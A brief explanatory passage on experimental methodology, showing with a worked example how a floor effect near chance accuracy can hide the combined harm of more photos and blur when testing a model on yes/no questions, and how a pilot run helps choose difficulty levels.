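A floor effect can be just as misleading when conditions combine. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% with one sharp photo, 60% with eight sharp photos and 65% with one blurred photo. If the two losses added up, its accuracy with eight blurred photos would be 35%, but it scores 52%. A model that guesses gets about 50% on balanced yes/no questions, so the score could hardly fall further, and the small drop from 60% doesn't show that blur does little harm once there are eight photos. A short trial run can prevent this mistake by showing which levels of blur keep accuracy well above chance in the hardest combination and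 below 100% in the easiest.
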